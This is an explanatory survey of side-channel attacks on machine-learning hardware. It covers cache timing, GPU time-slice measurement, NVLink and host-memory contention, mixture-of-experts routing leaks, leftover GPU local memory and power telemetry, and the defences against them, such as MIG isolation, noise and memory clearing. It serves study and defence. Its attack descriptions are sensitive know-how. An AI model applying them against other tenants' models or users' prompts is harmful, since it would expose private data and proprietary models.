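# Side-channel leakage from machine-learning hardware, and defence by isolation or synthetic noise

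## What a side channel is and how AI chips are shared

A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as its timing or power draw, that reveals something about the computation to someone who never reads its data. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer memory, traces the study of side channels to timing attacks on cryptographic systems that Paul Kocher published in 1996. The chips that run neural networks also have side channels. The most common of these chips is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and cloud companies often let several customers share one. Customers whose programs run on the same physical device are called co-tenants. A co-tenant can sometimes work out what another is running by timing its own program.

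Defenders can either isolate a workload on hardware that no other party uses or can observe, or add artificial activity (synthetic noise) to hide the workload's signature. Isolation leaves hardware idle, and noise takes extra energy or time. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that side-channel leaks are inherent in how the hardware works rather than the result of a mistake in one design, so engineers cannot simply remove them.

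### How a neural network runs on a GPU

A GPU consists of many small compute units working in parallel. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has up to 132. Each unit has a small private cache, which is fast memory for data in current use, and all the units share a larger one, the L2 cache. The GPU's main memory sits behind the L2 cache. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, used an H100 with 50 megabytes of L2 cache and 80 gigabytes of main memory. A link called PCIe connects the GPU to the host, the ordinary computer that sends it work.

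The GPU receives that work as kernels, which are functions that the host launches and the GPU runs across many threads at once. A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer combines its input with stored numbers called weights and passes the result on. A layer runs on the GPU as one or more kernels. The host program copies the weights and the input into GPU memory, launches the kernels in order and copies the result back.

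Running a trained network on an input, which engineers call inference, therefore produces a long and fairly regular sequence of kernels. *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads* (Gilman and Walls, 2021) describes an inference task as thousands of kernels executing one after another. The kernels vary considerably in how long they run and how much of the chip they need. Gilman and Walls counted the kernels too large to fit on the chip's compute units all at once. These made up 60% of the kernels for BERT, a language model, 49% for VGG-19, an image classifier, and about 2% for AlexNet, an older image classifier. The load on the chip rises and falls in a pattern that depends on the network's architecture, and most attacks start from that pattern.

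A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, about 280 times the capacity of the H100's L2 cache. The chip therefore has to read most of the weights from main memory every time the network runs. If another program tries to use the same memory channels at that moment, it has to wait. A slowdown caused by another program's use of the same hardware resource is called contention, and the slowed program can detect it using only a clock.

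Power follows the work as well. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for the power that a chip draws when its transistors switch:

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

Here $C$ is the capacitance the circuit has to charge, $V$ the supply voltage, $f$ the switching frequency and $\alpha$ the activity factor, the fraction of the time transistors are switching. $\alpha$ is high for a kernel that keeps the multipliers busy and low for one that mostly waits for memory. The data matter too, at a much finer scale. Overwriting 0000 with 1111 flips four bits, while overwriting 1110 with 1111 flips one.

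Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. In the decode phase, it produces the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. Gu and colleagues found that the two phases launch kernels in visibly different patterns. Because prefill takes longer for longer prompts and decode takes longer for longer answers, an observer who can tell the phases apart can estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

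In a conventional network, every input passes through every layer, so two prompts of the same length require nearly the same work even if their content differs. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about specialised neural-network chips, which follow a predetermined schedule without conditional branches. An observer can therefore learn only coarse facts from their timing, such as the total number of cycles a layer takes.

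Mixture-of-experts models weaken this protection because the input decides which parts of the network run. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 36 such layers with 128 experts each, and the router selects four per token. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *PolicySniff* that how much of this is visible from outside depends on the software. An "eager" implementation runs each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, while a "fused" one batches them into a fixed sequence of kernels. On an eager implementation, the researchers could tell from a neighbouring process which of two confidential approval rules an AI agent was following.

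### Three ways to share one GPU

The simplest arrangement gives each customer a whole GPU. This wastes capacity when the customer's program uses only part of the GPU, so NVIDIA offers three ways to share one.

By default, programs share a GPU through time slicing, in which the scheduler runs each program in turn for a short interval. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, explains that only one program's context, meaning its memory and its state on the GPU, is active during a slice, and that program has the whole chip to itself until the slice ends. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) states that all processes get an equal share of time, but there is no memory or fault isolation between them. The lack of memory isolation is probably less serious than it sounds, because NVIDIA also states that every context has its own address space, so one program cannot simply read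 another's data. The two statements are consistent if "memory isolation" means a reserved portion of memory, which time slicing does not provide.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several programs run on a GPU at the same time. The programs keep separate address spaces, but NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that kernels from different programs may run on the same compute unit. An administrator can cap the share of the chip that each program uses, but the cap doesn't reserve that share for the program. A fatal error in one program affects all the others on that GPU. NVIDIA built MPS for cooperating processes that belong to one user. It also has a multi-user mode, which NVIDIA says removes isolation between users.

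Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) physically divides a chip into as many as seven instances. NVIDIA introduced it in 2020 with the A100, an earlier data-centre GPU. According to *Concepts*, part of NVIDIA's MIG manual, the hardware splits memory into eighths and compute units into sevenths, and an instance combines some of each. The smallest instance on a 40-gigabyte A100 has 5 gigabytes of memory, an eighth of the L2 cache and a seventh of the compute units. NVIDIA says each instance has a separate path through the whole memory system, from the ports of the on-chip network to the memory controllers. It markets the instances on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations as "fully isolated", although researchers have since found signals that cross the partition.

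Microsoft supports all three modes for groups of GPU machines on its Azure cloud. It recommends MIG for production work, time slices for experiments with variable loads, and MPS for jobs that need low latency and high throughput. Operators can also combine modes. For example, if they run time slices inside a MIG instance, the customers within that instance again share nearly everything.

| Resource | Time slices | MPS | MIG |
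|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | All programs, in turn | All programs, at once | Separate for each instance |
| L2 cache | Shared | Shared | Separate slices |
| Memory channels | All programs, in turn | All programs, at once | Separate |
| PCIe link to the host | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Power supply and board power sensor | Shared | Shared | Shared |

The bottom two rows, the PCIe link and power, are the problem cases. Gu and colleagues list the PCIe link among the components that MIG does not guarantee to protect. The GPU also reports telemetry (power, temperature and utilisation readings) to software. The power reading covers the entire board, even when MIG has divided it among tenants. Fu and colleagues could get this reading from inside a neighbouring instance through NVIDIA's ordinary management library.

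Renting a whole GPU removes most of the sharing listed in the table, but the customer still shares the machine with others. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that two GPUs in one server can exchange data with the same host memory, where traffic from one can delay the other. Many servers also join their GPUs directly through a fast link called NVLink. *NVBleed* (2025) reports that NVIDIA gives ordinary users access to counters of NVLink traffic, and that these counters leak information from one application to another.

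### Profiling and classification

Attacks on machine-learning hardware usually have two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs known workloads on similar hardware and records a trace (a series of measurements over time) of each. In the classification phase, the attacker records a trace while the victim (the workload whose secrets are at stake) runs, and looks for the known workload whose trace is most similar.

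Suppose a co-tenant has already profiled two models and wants to know which one a neighbour is running. It repeatedly reads its own memory and notes the average time per read, in nanoseconds, in each of four successive windows.

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of model A | 210 | 260 | 210 | 260 |
| Profile of model B | 210 | 210 | 260 | 260 |
| Victim's trace | 215 | 250 | 220 | 255 |

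Both models average 235 over the four windows, so the attacker has to tell them apart by the shape of the trace. The squared differences between the victim's trace and each profile add up to 250 for model A and 3,250 for model B, so the attacker concludes that the neighbour is running A.

Real traces hold many more points, and a machine-learning classifier usually replaces the sum of squares. Kim and colleagues trained one to tell 20 image models apart by the lengths of their time slices. The output can also be a number, such as the length of a language model's answer. To estimate that length, Song and colleagues used one run of the victim program to fit a curve from the duration of the contention to the number of tokens, then applied the curve blind to a fresh run.

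Several weaknesses in the method affect how to read any accuracy figure. The classifier can only choose from a list, so if the neighbour in the example were running some model C, the sum of squares would still be lower for A or for B, and the attacker would get a confident wrong answer. The length of the list also sets the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely candidates and 5% with twenty. The attacker has to find where each request starts and ends in a continuous trace. Song and colleagues call this the fragile step, because a drifting baseline or closely spaced requests can merge two intervals or split one. Profiles also tend to be specific to the setup they were built for. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knew the model, the two candidate rules and the exact task, and built its profiles on the very GPU that the victim used.

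Some attacks skip profiling. Sanjaya and colleagues describe correlation power analysis, in which the attacker guesses a small piece of the secret, calculates how the power should vary if the guess were right, and keeps the guess whose prediction best matches the measurements. The attack needs a signal fine enough to reflect individual values, which normally requires physical access.

### Who is watching, and for what

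How much an attacker can measure depends on its access, and a co-tenant with ordinary rights can measure the least. Under Song and colleagues' strict definition, such an attacker can allocate its own memory, run ordinary GPU code and read a clock, but has no administrator rights and no access to the victim's data or query interface. It also cannot read the hardware performance counters, which tally events such as cache misses. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's profiling tool, which relies on those counters, typically requires privileged access and that security-sensitive sites disable it. Driver settings partly determine what a co-tenant can measure, as the readable NVLink counters show.

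The machine's operator has administrator rights and can read every counter and sensor. In an ordinary deployment, the operator hardly needs a side channel because, as Lee and colleagues observe, someone with full control of the host can potentially access its data directly. Under confidential computing, the hardware encrypts a workload's memory and proves to the customer which software is running. The operator then cannot read the data directly, and side channels become the main way to learn about it.

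Someone with a probe near the chip can record its power use or electromagnetic emissions in far more detail than any software reading offers. They may also tap the wires between a processor and separate memory chips, though Lee and colleagues note that this isn't possible when the memory is inside the processor's own package, as on large GPUs. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, regard cameras, drones and vehicles as the exposed devices, because strangers can get hold of them. Sanjaya and colleagues also list ways to get a power trace without a probe, including software interfaces that report power and remote methods that turn changes in power into differences in timing.

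Attackers' targets vary just as much. Mohammadi and colleagues sort them into the model's architecture, parameters and inputs, and the type of workload should be added to that list.

- **Model identity or architecture.** The attacker wants to know which known model is running, or the order and size of the layers in an unknown one. Coarse timing or power can be enough, because each architecture has its own sequence of kernels.
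- **Weights.** These are the expensive product of training and by far the largest secret. A cryptographic key may be 256 bits long; a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits.
- **User inputs.** An attacker may try to reconstruct an input, such as an image, but in the shared-GPU experiments on language models the prize is an attribute: the length of a prompt or an answer, the topic, or whether the model refused the request. Song and colleagues inferred refusals from duration alone, which works only for models whose refusals are shorter than their answers.
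- **Type of workload.** Here the question is only what sort of program is running, for instance whether a neighbour is training a model, answering queries or drawing web pages.

How worrying a result is depends on who is observing and what they are after. A co-tenant who identifies a published model learns only a little, though anyone can rent that access. Extracting weights with a probe is far more damaging, but requires possession of the device.

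### Covert channels, leftover data and induced faults

A covert channel uses the same kind of signal as a side channel, but the sender cooperates. One program deliberately creates contention to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, and a second program elsewhere on the machine times its own work to read the bits. Researchers build covert channels mainly to measure how many bits per second a leak can carry. Song and colleagues reached 20 bits per second between two GPUs. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes 13 seconds, while sending the 7-billion-weight model above would take about 177 years. A covert-channel rate is a poor guide to how fast secrets leak by accident, because an unwitting victim does not time its activity to make the signal easy to read.

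Leftover data differs from a side channel because the attacker reads the data directly instead of inferring it. If the system does not clear memory after a program finishes, the next program can read what was left there. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), which *Memory DisOrder* (2026) cites, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf recovered language-model responses from GPU local memory this way. Cold-boot attacks, which Lee and colleagues describe, rely on memory chips that hold their contents briefly after the power goes off. Clearing memory between users stops the next program from reading leftover data, but it does not prevent leaks through timing or power.

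An attacker who induces faults changes the computation, whereas one who uses a side channel only observes it. The attacker can disturb the clock or the supply voltage until the chip makes errors. Rowhammer needs no physical access. A program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in the rows next to them. Researchers have used Rowhammer on GPUs, first to corrupt a model's weights and later to take control of the whole system, an attack described in heise online's *GPUBreach*. The surveys disagree on where to draw the line between fault injection and side-channel attacks. *Memory Under Siege* makes fault injection one of its five classes of side-channel attack, and Mohammadi and colleagues include it among "active" ones. The two are separate problems for defence, since noise that hides a power trace will not stop a bit from flipping.

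## Leakage through shared caches, memory and scheduling

The best-studied kind of contention is competition for space in a cache. Researchers first exploited it on ordinary processors (CPUs) and later on GPUs.

### Timing a shared cache

A cache stores data in small blocks called lines and groups the lines into sets. The data's memory address determines which set it goes into. When a set is full, the cache evicts an old line to make room for a new one, even if the old line belongs to a different program.

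In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker first fills a cache set with its own data. It waits while the victim runs, then reads the same data and times each read. Fast reads mean the data is still in the cache, so the victim has probably not used that set. A slow read means something evicted the attacker's data. The attacker then knows that some other program used an address belonging to that set, but not which address or which program.

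Flush+Reload is more precise but requires memory that both programs share. Operating systems usually keep one copy of a common software library in memory for every program that uses it. The attacker picks a function in that library and uses a processor instruction to flush the line holding its code from the cache. After a short wait, the attacker times how long the line takes to load. A fast load means the victim called the function during the wait, which brought the line back into the cache. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Flush+Reload produced less noise than Prime+Probe in attacks on neural networks.

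Cache attacks on GPUs came later. Kim and colleagues describe two such attacks. One needs no clock because it uses a GPU instruction that discards cache lines, and the other runs through a browser's GPU interface. These attacks recovered keystrokes, visited websites and an encryption key, but not neural networks.

### From function calls to layer sizes

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used both methods to recover the architecture of networks running on a CPU. These networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices with a library function called GEMM (general matrix multiply). Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so GEMM cuts them into tiles and processes them in nested loops. An attacker with a copy of the library can look up the step size of each loop, count the passes through it, and estimate the size of the matrix.

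To count the passes, Yan and colleagues monitored two helper functions that copy tiles into place before the multiplication. They chose addresses inside the functions' loops, so a cluster of slow reads showed when each function was running. According to *Cache Telepathy*, Prime+Probe worked even when the attacker and victim ran on different cores, because the cores share the last-level cache. In these tests, Prime+Probe was as accurate as Flush+Reload.

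A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. The library can arrange these filters into a matrix with one row per filter. The number of columns is the filter's width times its height times the number of input channels. If the loops advance by 64 rows or columns at a time, and the attacker counts 8 passes over the rows and 36 over the columns, the matrix has between 449 and 512 rows and between 2,241 and 2,304 columns. Designers like round numbers, so 512 filters is a good guess. If the previous layer had 256 filters, this layer has 256 input channels. The only multiple of 256 in the column range is 2,304, which gives nine values per channel, or a 3 × 3 filter.

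The order of the GEMM calls gives the order of the layers. Some details stay ambiguous, so the attack narrows the search to a set of candidate architectures. Yan and colleagues measured this reduction for the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

*Cache Telepathy* is now mainly a historical case because large models usually run on GPUs, but work on CPUs has continued. Mohammadi and colleagues list DeepCache, which also recovers the structure of convolutional networks through the cache. *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* describes a different use of Flush+Reload, in which the attacker records which parts of a network's computation run and infers the label of the victim's private input.

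### Memory traffic and context switches

On a GPU, an observer can also try to recognise each kernel by how much data it moves. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) presented an attack that became known as DeepSniffer. It uses four features of each kernel:

- how long the kernel runs
- how much data it reads from memory and how much it writes
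- the ratio of its input to its output, taking the previous kernel's output as the input
- how far back in the sequence the kernels it depends on are

An activation layer, which transforms each value separately, has a ratio of 1. A pooling layer that keeps the largest of every four values has a ratio of 4. The last feature helps find shortcuts in networks such as ResNet, where a layer combines the previous layer's output with that of a much earlier one.

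These features were not enough to identify a layer, because kernels from different types of layer can look alike. DeepSniffer therefore also learned which layers tend to follow which. Designers and automated architecture searches mostly arrange layers in familiar orders, so an unconventional network would presumably be harder to recover.

Recovering a network's architecture makes other attacks easier, such as those using adversarial inputs, which have small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can build a substitute network with the same architecture and use it to design the changes. According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices*, knowing the architecture raised the success rate of targeted attacks to 75.9%, from a range of 14.6% to 25.5%. But the attacker needed records of the addresses sent to the GPU's memory chips and of traffic on the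 PCIe link. Tapping the wires to collect these records takes physical access, so a co-tenant would need some other side channel that reveals the same data volumes.

Leaky DNN (2020) obtained architectural details from software alone, using the switches between programs on a time-sliced GPU. A program that resumes after a switch may have to fetch its data again because the other program has evicted it from the caches. The amount of extra work depends on what the other program was doing. According to Kim and colleagues, the attack measured this work with NVIDIA's performance counters and inferred layer settings while another virtual machine on the same GPU trained either a small multilayer network, ZFNet or VGG-16. NVIDIA had restricted the counters to privileged users after an earlier attack, but Leaky DNN got around this by installing an older driver in the attacker's own virtual machine.

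### Measuring time slices with an empty loop

TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, which Kim and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2026, measures how long another program's time slices last. It works without performance counters or a contended cache.

NVIDIA does not fully disclose how long a slice can be, so the researchers measured it with a kernel that runs an empty loop in a single thread. The kernel uses almost none of the GPU, and its duration depends only on the number of loop passes. The researchers recorded the time before and after it, at a resolution of half a microsecond, using standard functions that any program on an NVIDIA GPU can call.

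They then ran the loop alongside a program that kept launching matrix multiplications of about 1.8 ms each. Loops of up to 2.0 ms took the same time as they did alone. At 2.1 ms, the measured time jumped by about 2 ms, because the scheduler had paused the loop at the end of its slice, run one multiplication and resumed it, with about 0.2 ms of overhead. A slice therefore lasts at most about 2 ms, and a program that finishes sooner gives up the rest. All three GPUs in the study had the same limit.

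For the attack on an RTX 3080, Kim and colleagues set the loop to 2.5 ms. It always needs two slices, and one of the victim's slices falls in between:

$$T_{\text{measured}} \approx 2.5\ \text{ms} + T_{\text{victim}} + 0.2\ \text{ms}$$

A victim slice of 0.5 ms gives a reading of 3.2 ms. Longer loops worked less well because each reading added up several of the victim's slices. Readings are also somewhat ambiguous when a victim kernel exceeds the limit, because the scheduler splits the kernel and the attacker may measure either the full slice or the remainder.

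To test the attack, the researchers trained 20 image models on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Some of the models were similar. VGG-13, for example, has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern spanned more readings. The classifier had to identify a model from one pass through 4,000 training images.

The classifier's average F1 score over three consumer GPUs was 94.4%, whereas random guessing would be right 5% of the time. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the classifier is right when it names a model) and recall (how many of that model's runs it identifies). The attacker doesn't need to know the training data, since the score was 94.8% when the victim trained on the images the attacker had used for profiling and 94.0% when the images were different.

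Background load hurt the attack much more. On an RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues added one, two or three copies of another program during profiling and during the attack. The F1 scores were:

| Copies during profiling | 1 during attack | 2 during attack | 3 during attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The average over all nine combinations is 73.7%. It is higher with a constant load, at 85.9%, because the classifier learns the victim's pattern and the background together. When the load changes, the gap between the attacker's two slices contains a different mixture of other programs' work, so the same victim produces readings the classifier has never seen. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the current load with NVIDIA's ordinary monitoring tool and adapt. If that works, the constant-load scores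 better indicate what a careful attacker can do.

All these results are for training, which repeats the same steps many times and so gives the attacker many chances to observe them. The researchers did not test whether one short query to a trained model leaves enough of a pattern for the attack to work. MPS removes time slices between ordinary computing programs, so the attacker can't observe them. The attack still works on graphics programs, which MPS doesn't cover, and it identified 200 websites in the Chrome browser with about 93% accuracy.

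Partitioning the cache or restricting performance counters does little against this attack, because the attack uses neither. Kim and colleagues propose making timers coarser, varying the time-slice limit or making all time slices equal in length. Another option is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which schedules each instance separately, though other signals still cross its partitions.

### Traffic between GPUs

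A large network often runs on several GPUs, which exchange data as they work. *NVBleed* describes how a program on one GPU can observe traffic on the NVLink connection it shares with a victim on another GPU. The program repeatedly copies 256 bytes, the most that fits in one packet, across the link and times each copy. Even a 4-byte transfer by another program could slow a copy by more than 10%.

The researchers ran the attack on a server with eight P100 GPUs and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. The victim ran one of 18 applications: eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training. The classifier learned from 40 traces of each application, and the researchers tested it on another ten. Its best F1 scores, with and without NVIDIA's traffic counters, were:

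| Machine and signal | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, timing only | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| P100, timing and counters | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| V100, timing only | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| V100, timing and counters | 98% | 89% | 85% |

Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. The test is fairly easy in one respect, because all ten networks trained on the same set of handwritten digits with the same batch size. The researchers left recovering layer settings to future work.

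A 2019 driver update lets administrators block the counters, but cloud customers can often install an older driver, and the counters then reveal patterns even from another virtual machine. Limiting how often a program can read the counters helps only partly. In a separate test with 50 animated characters, where guessing would be right 2% of the time, one reading per second still gave an F1 score above 40%.

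As a covert channel, the link carried 70.6 kilobits per second, about 3,500 times the rate that Song and colleagues reached through host memory. Its error rate was 4.8%. The counters carried less than 2 kilobits per second because the profiling software is slow. Both GPU models are old, and the researchers did not test the later NVLink generation or the switch chips that connect GPUs in newer servers.

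### When the input changes the work

In a mixture-of-experts model, the user's input determines which experts run. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the prompts and answers from which experts ran.

Let $S_{i,t}$ be 1 if the router sends token $t$ to expert $i$, and 0 otherwise. During prefill, the model handles all $N$ tokens of the prompt together, so an observer can learn only how many tokens each expert receives:

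$$L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} S_{i,t}$$

Ding and colleagues call this the expert load. During decode, an observer can learn which experts ran for each token of the answer.

The main target was DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open-weight language model with 26 layers of 64 experts each. It uses six experts per layer for every token. Prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia produced significantly different loads on 353 of the 1,664 experts. For liver cancer and colon cancer, the loads differed significantly on 85 experts.

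The attacker can measure both quantities on either kind of processor:

- **Expert load on a CPU.** The attacker shares a core with the victim and times its own cache accesses to find when each expert starts and stops. An expert with more tokens runs for longer.
- **Expert load on a GPU.** NVIDIA's profiling tool reports how many threads each expert's kernel uses, which is proportional to the number of tokens.
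- **Experts per token on a CPU.** The attacker asks the operating system to move one page of each expert's weights out of memory. After the model has produced a token, the pages that load quickly belong to the experts it used. This identified 99.2% of the active experts.
- **Experts per token on a GPU.** The attacker uses the cache that stores recent address translations. It clears out the old entries by reading a large buffer, waits for one token, and then times a read from each expert's weights. This identified 94.3%, partly because neighbouring experts share entries.

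The researchers first built a classifier to guess which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health record mentioned. It was right 99.8% of the time on both the CPU and the GPU. These records followed a known template of about 50 tokens, so little except the private details changed between them. The researchers also tested free text of similar length, which is closer to what people type into a chatbot. Accuracy there was 56.5%, compared with 0.9% expected from guessing. For that test, they took the expert loads directly from the model's software rather than through a side channel.

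Ding and colleagues also reconstructed answers word by word, recovering 92.8% of the tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. Many errors were near-synonyms, such as "home" for "house", but the method also turned the year 1999 into 1989. The researchers had trained the classifier on the same kind of text as the answers. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, again with direct access to the experts, accuracy fell to between 68% and 86%.

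Other users of the same model add noise. With three of them active, the share of experts the attack identified fell to about 81% on the CPU and 68% on the GPU. Models with fewer experts also leak less. On TinyMixtral, which has four per layer, the attack identified the illness in short free text 9.5% of the time.

These attacks are less of a threat than their accuracy alone would imply, because of the access they require. Ordinary users often can't use the profiling tool. The attack on address translations requires the attacker and victim to share the model's weights in GPU memory, but separate GPU programs normally have separate address spaces. The attacks also rely on software that runs the experts one after another. A related attack needs only a service's response times. If the service reuses cached prompts across customers, a guess that matches the start of another customer's prompt gets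 a faster reply.

Images can also change the workload. Ding and colleagues used the expert loads of a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to identify the person in a photograph from a list of 300, and were right 25% of the time. They also used the loads to predict 40 yes-or-no facial attributes, with an average accuracy of 85%. That figure is less impressive than it looks. Some of the attributes predicted best, such as baldness, are rare, so always answering "no" would also score well on them.

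Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, found a simpler leak in vision-language models that run on a user's own computer. Older models resize every picture to the same square. Newer ones preserve detail by cutting the picture into a grid of $m \times n$ patches that suits its shape, and they add a reduced view of the whole:

$$N_{\text{patches}} = mn + 1$$

A portrait picture with a 1 × 2 grid becomes three patches, while a square one with a 2 × 2 grid becomes five. On an Intel desktop processor, LLaVA-NeXT took about 48 seconds for a portrait picture and 110 seconds for a square one. Any program on the computer can measure a difference that large from overall processor activity. Qwen2-VL took about 60% longer for square pictures. An older version of LLaVA that resizes every picture took nearly the same time for all shapes.

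The researchers also looked for signs of what the pictures showed. Among pictures of the same size, synthetic X-rays caused about 17.9 billion misses in the processor's last-level cache and synthetic documents 17.6 billion. A classifier that combined run time with cache misses sorted pictures into four classes with 84% accuracy. Two of the classes contained only portrait pictures and two only square ones, so run time alone narrowed the choice to two. The 84% should therefore be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, rather than the 25% expected from guessing among four. The cache signal disappeared on an AMD processor with a larger cache, although the timing difference remained.

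Padding every picture to five patches would hide its shape, but a portrait picture would then take about 126% longer. Hadad and Guri suggest a privacy mode that goes back to a fixed size, which would lose some detail. They recommend hiding the content by blocking access to the cache counters or, failing that, adding dummy memory traffic.

### Data left in memory

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) read leftover data directly from GPU local memory, so they did not need to measure timing. Local memory is a small, fast store inside each compute unit, where a kernel keeps data it uses repeatedly. The attacker launches a kernel that copies out whatever the previous kernel left there, which takes fewer than ten lines of code. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attack recovered about 5.5 megabytes per kernel, or 181 megabytes over one query to a language model with 7 billion weights.

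Sorensen and Khlaaf reconstructed a language model's answers from data read from local memory. The attacker first collects fragments of the weights, uses them to identify which public model the victim is running, and downloads the complete weights. The model's final layer multiplies a large weight matrix by an input of only 4 kilobytes, which fits in local memory. The attacker copies that input and repeats the multiplication to obtain the next token of the answer. Some tokens were missing, duplicated or slightly wrong, but the text remained readable. To simplify the attack for the demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced one of the victim program's multiplication routines with a more conventional one.

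Researchers found the flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google found it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected. The remedy is to overwrite local memory with zeros after every kernel.

For this fix to work, the GPU has to finish the computation and clear local memory without letting another program run in between. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared local memory, but it used a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel could run before it. By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips and Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices, while AMD was still working on a solution.

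## Leakage through shared power

Programs running on separate parts of a chip usually share a power supply. In the formula $P = \alpha C V^2 f$, a program mainly affects the activity factor $\alpha$, through the amount of work it does and, to a lesser extent, the data it processes.

Researchers often estimate how data affects power use by counting the 1s in a binary number, which they call its Hamming weight. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, explain that multiplying a value with more 1s tends to cause more switching and so draws more current. An observer who measures that current learns roughly how many 1s a pixel contains, rather than its brightness. For example, the brightness values 127 and 128 look almost identical in an image, but their binary forms, 01111111 and 10000000, have Hamming weights of 7 and 1.

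Extra current also lowers the supply voltage slightly, because the wiring in the chip and its package has resistance and inductance. Logic gates respond more slowly at a lower voltage. Someone without a probe can read the device's own sensors, time the changes the chip makes to save power or, on some chips, build a circuit that uses this slowdown to measure the voltage.

### Reading the device's own sensors

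Processors measure their own power use so that software can manage heat and energy. On Intel processors, ordinary programs could once read these measurements through an interface called RAPL, and an attack named PLATYPUS used them to recover encryption keys. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each reading covered many encryptions and that Linux restricted the interface after the attack became public.

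GPUs have similar sensors. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used them to identify transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They read power and temperature about seven times a second with NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, which needs no administrator rights.

Chaudhuri and colleagues first ran their own small translation models on a laptop GPU, the GTX 1660 Ti. These models have an encoder, which reads the whole input sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation word by word. Power reached about 6 watts while the encoder ran and 20 watts during decoding, when it climbed in steps. Models with more layers had more steps. They attribute the climb to the decoder's input, which grows with each new word. A convolutional network used a steady 27.5 watts.

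One short inference gives only a few readings at this rate, so for the main tests the researchers ran each model repeatedly for 120 seconds on an A40, a data-centre GPU. This gave about 840 readings each of power and temperature. Temperature helps tell the models apart because it rises faster under a larger model. The researchers recorded 100 traces of each model, let the GPU cool to 28°C between runs, and trained a classifier on 80% of the traces.

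The test used eight public language models (four sizes of T5, two models from Meta, and one each from Google and MarianMT) and eight vision transformers from Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. One classifier predicted the model's family. Others then predicted the number of layers or of attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer that relate tokens to one another. The last column below shows the accuracy an attacker would get by always guessing the most common answer.

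| Task | Possible answers | Average accuracy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of a language model | 4 | 89% | 50% |
| Attention heads in a T5 model | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Layers in a Meta language model | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Family of a vision model | 4 | 85% | 38% |
| Attention heads in a Meta vision model | 3 | 100% | 33% |

The perfect scores are for fairly easy choices. For example, one of Meta's language models has twice as many layers as the other, so it does far more work per word. The classifier also did well on the researchers' own models, which were more alike. It always identified the number of heads correctly, and it identified the number of layers with at least 96% accuracy.

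The classifier still identified the language-model family 89% of the time when a matrix multiplication ran alongside the victim on the GPU, and its accuracy fell only slightly with three or four programs running at once.

Chaudhuri and colleagues then used the recovered details to build substitutes for two of Google's vision models. Adversarial images designed using the substitutes fooled the originals 83% to 99% of the time. The researchers did not report how well a substitute with the wrong architecture would have done, so it is unclear how much the leaked details helped.

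*Energon* describes an attacker in one MIG instance and a victim in another, but the A40 does not support MIG, so the tests with background programs only approximate that setting. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should turn telemetry off for security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG. It also said it was evaluating how much telemetry it could safely expose.

### Estimating a user's age from whole-device power

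*PolicySniff* showed that a neighbouring MIG instance can read whole-device power. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu and colleagues later used the same reading to estimate a user's age.

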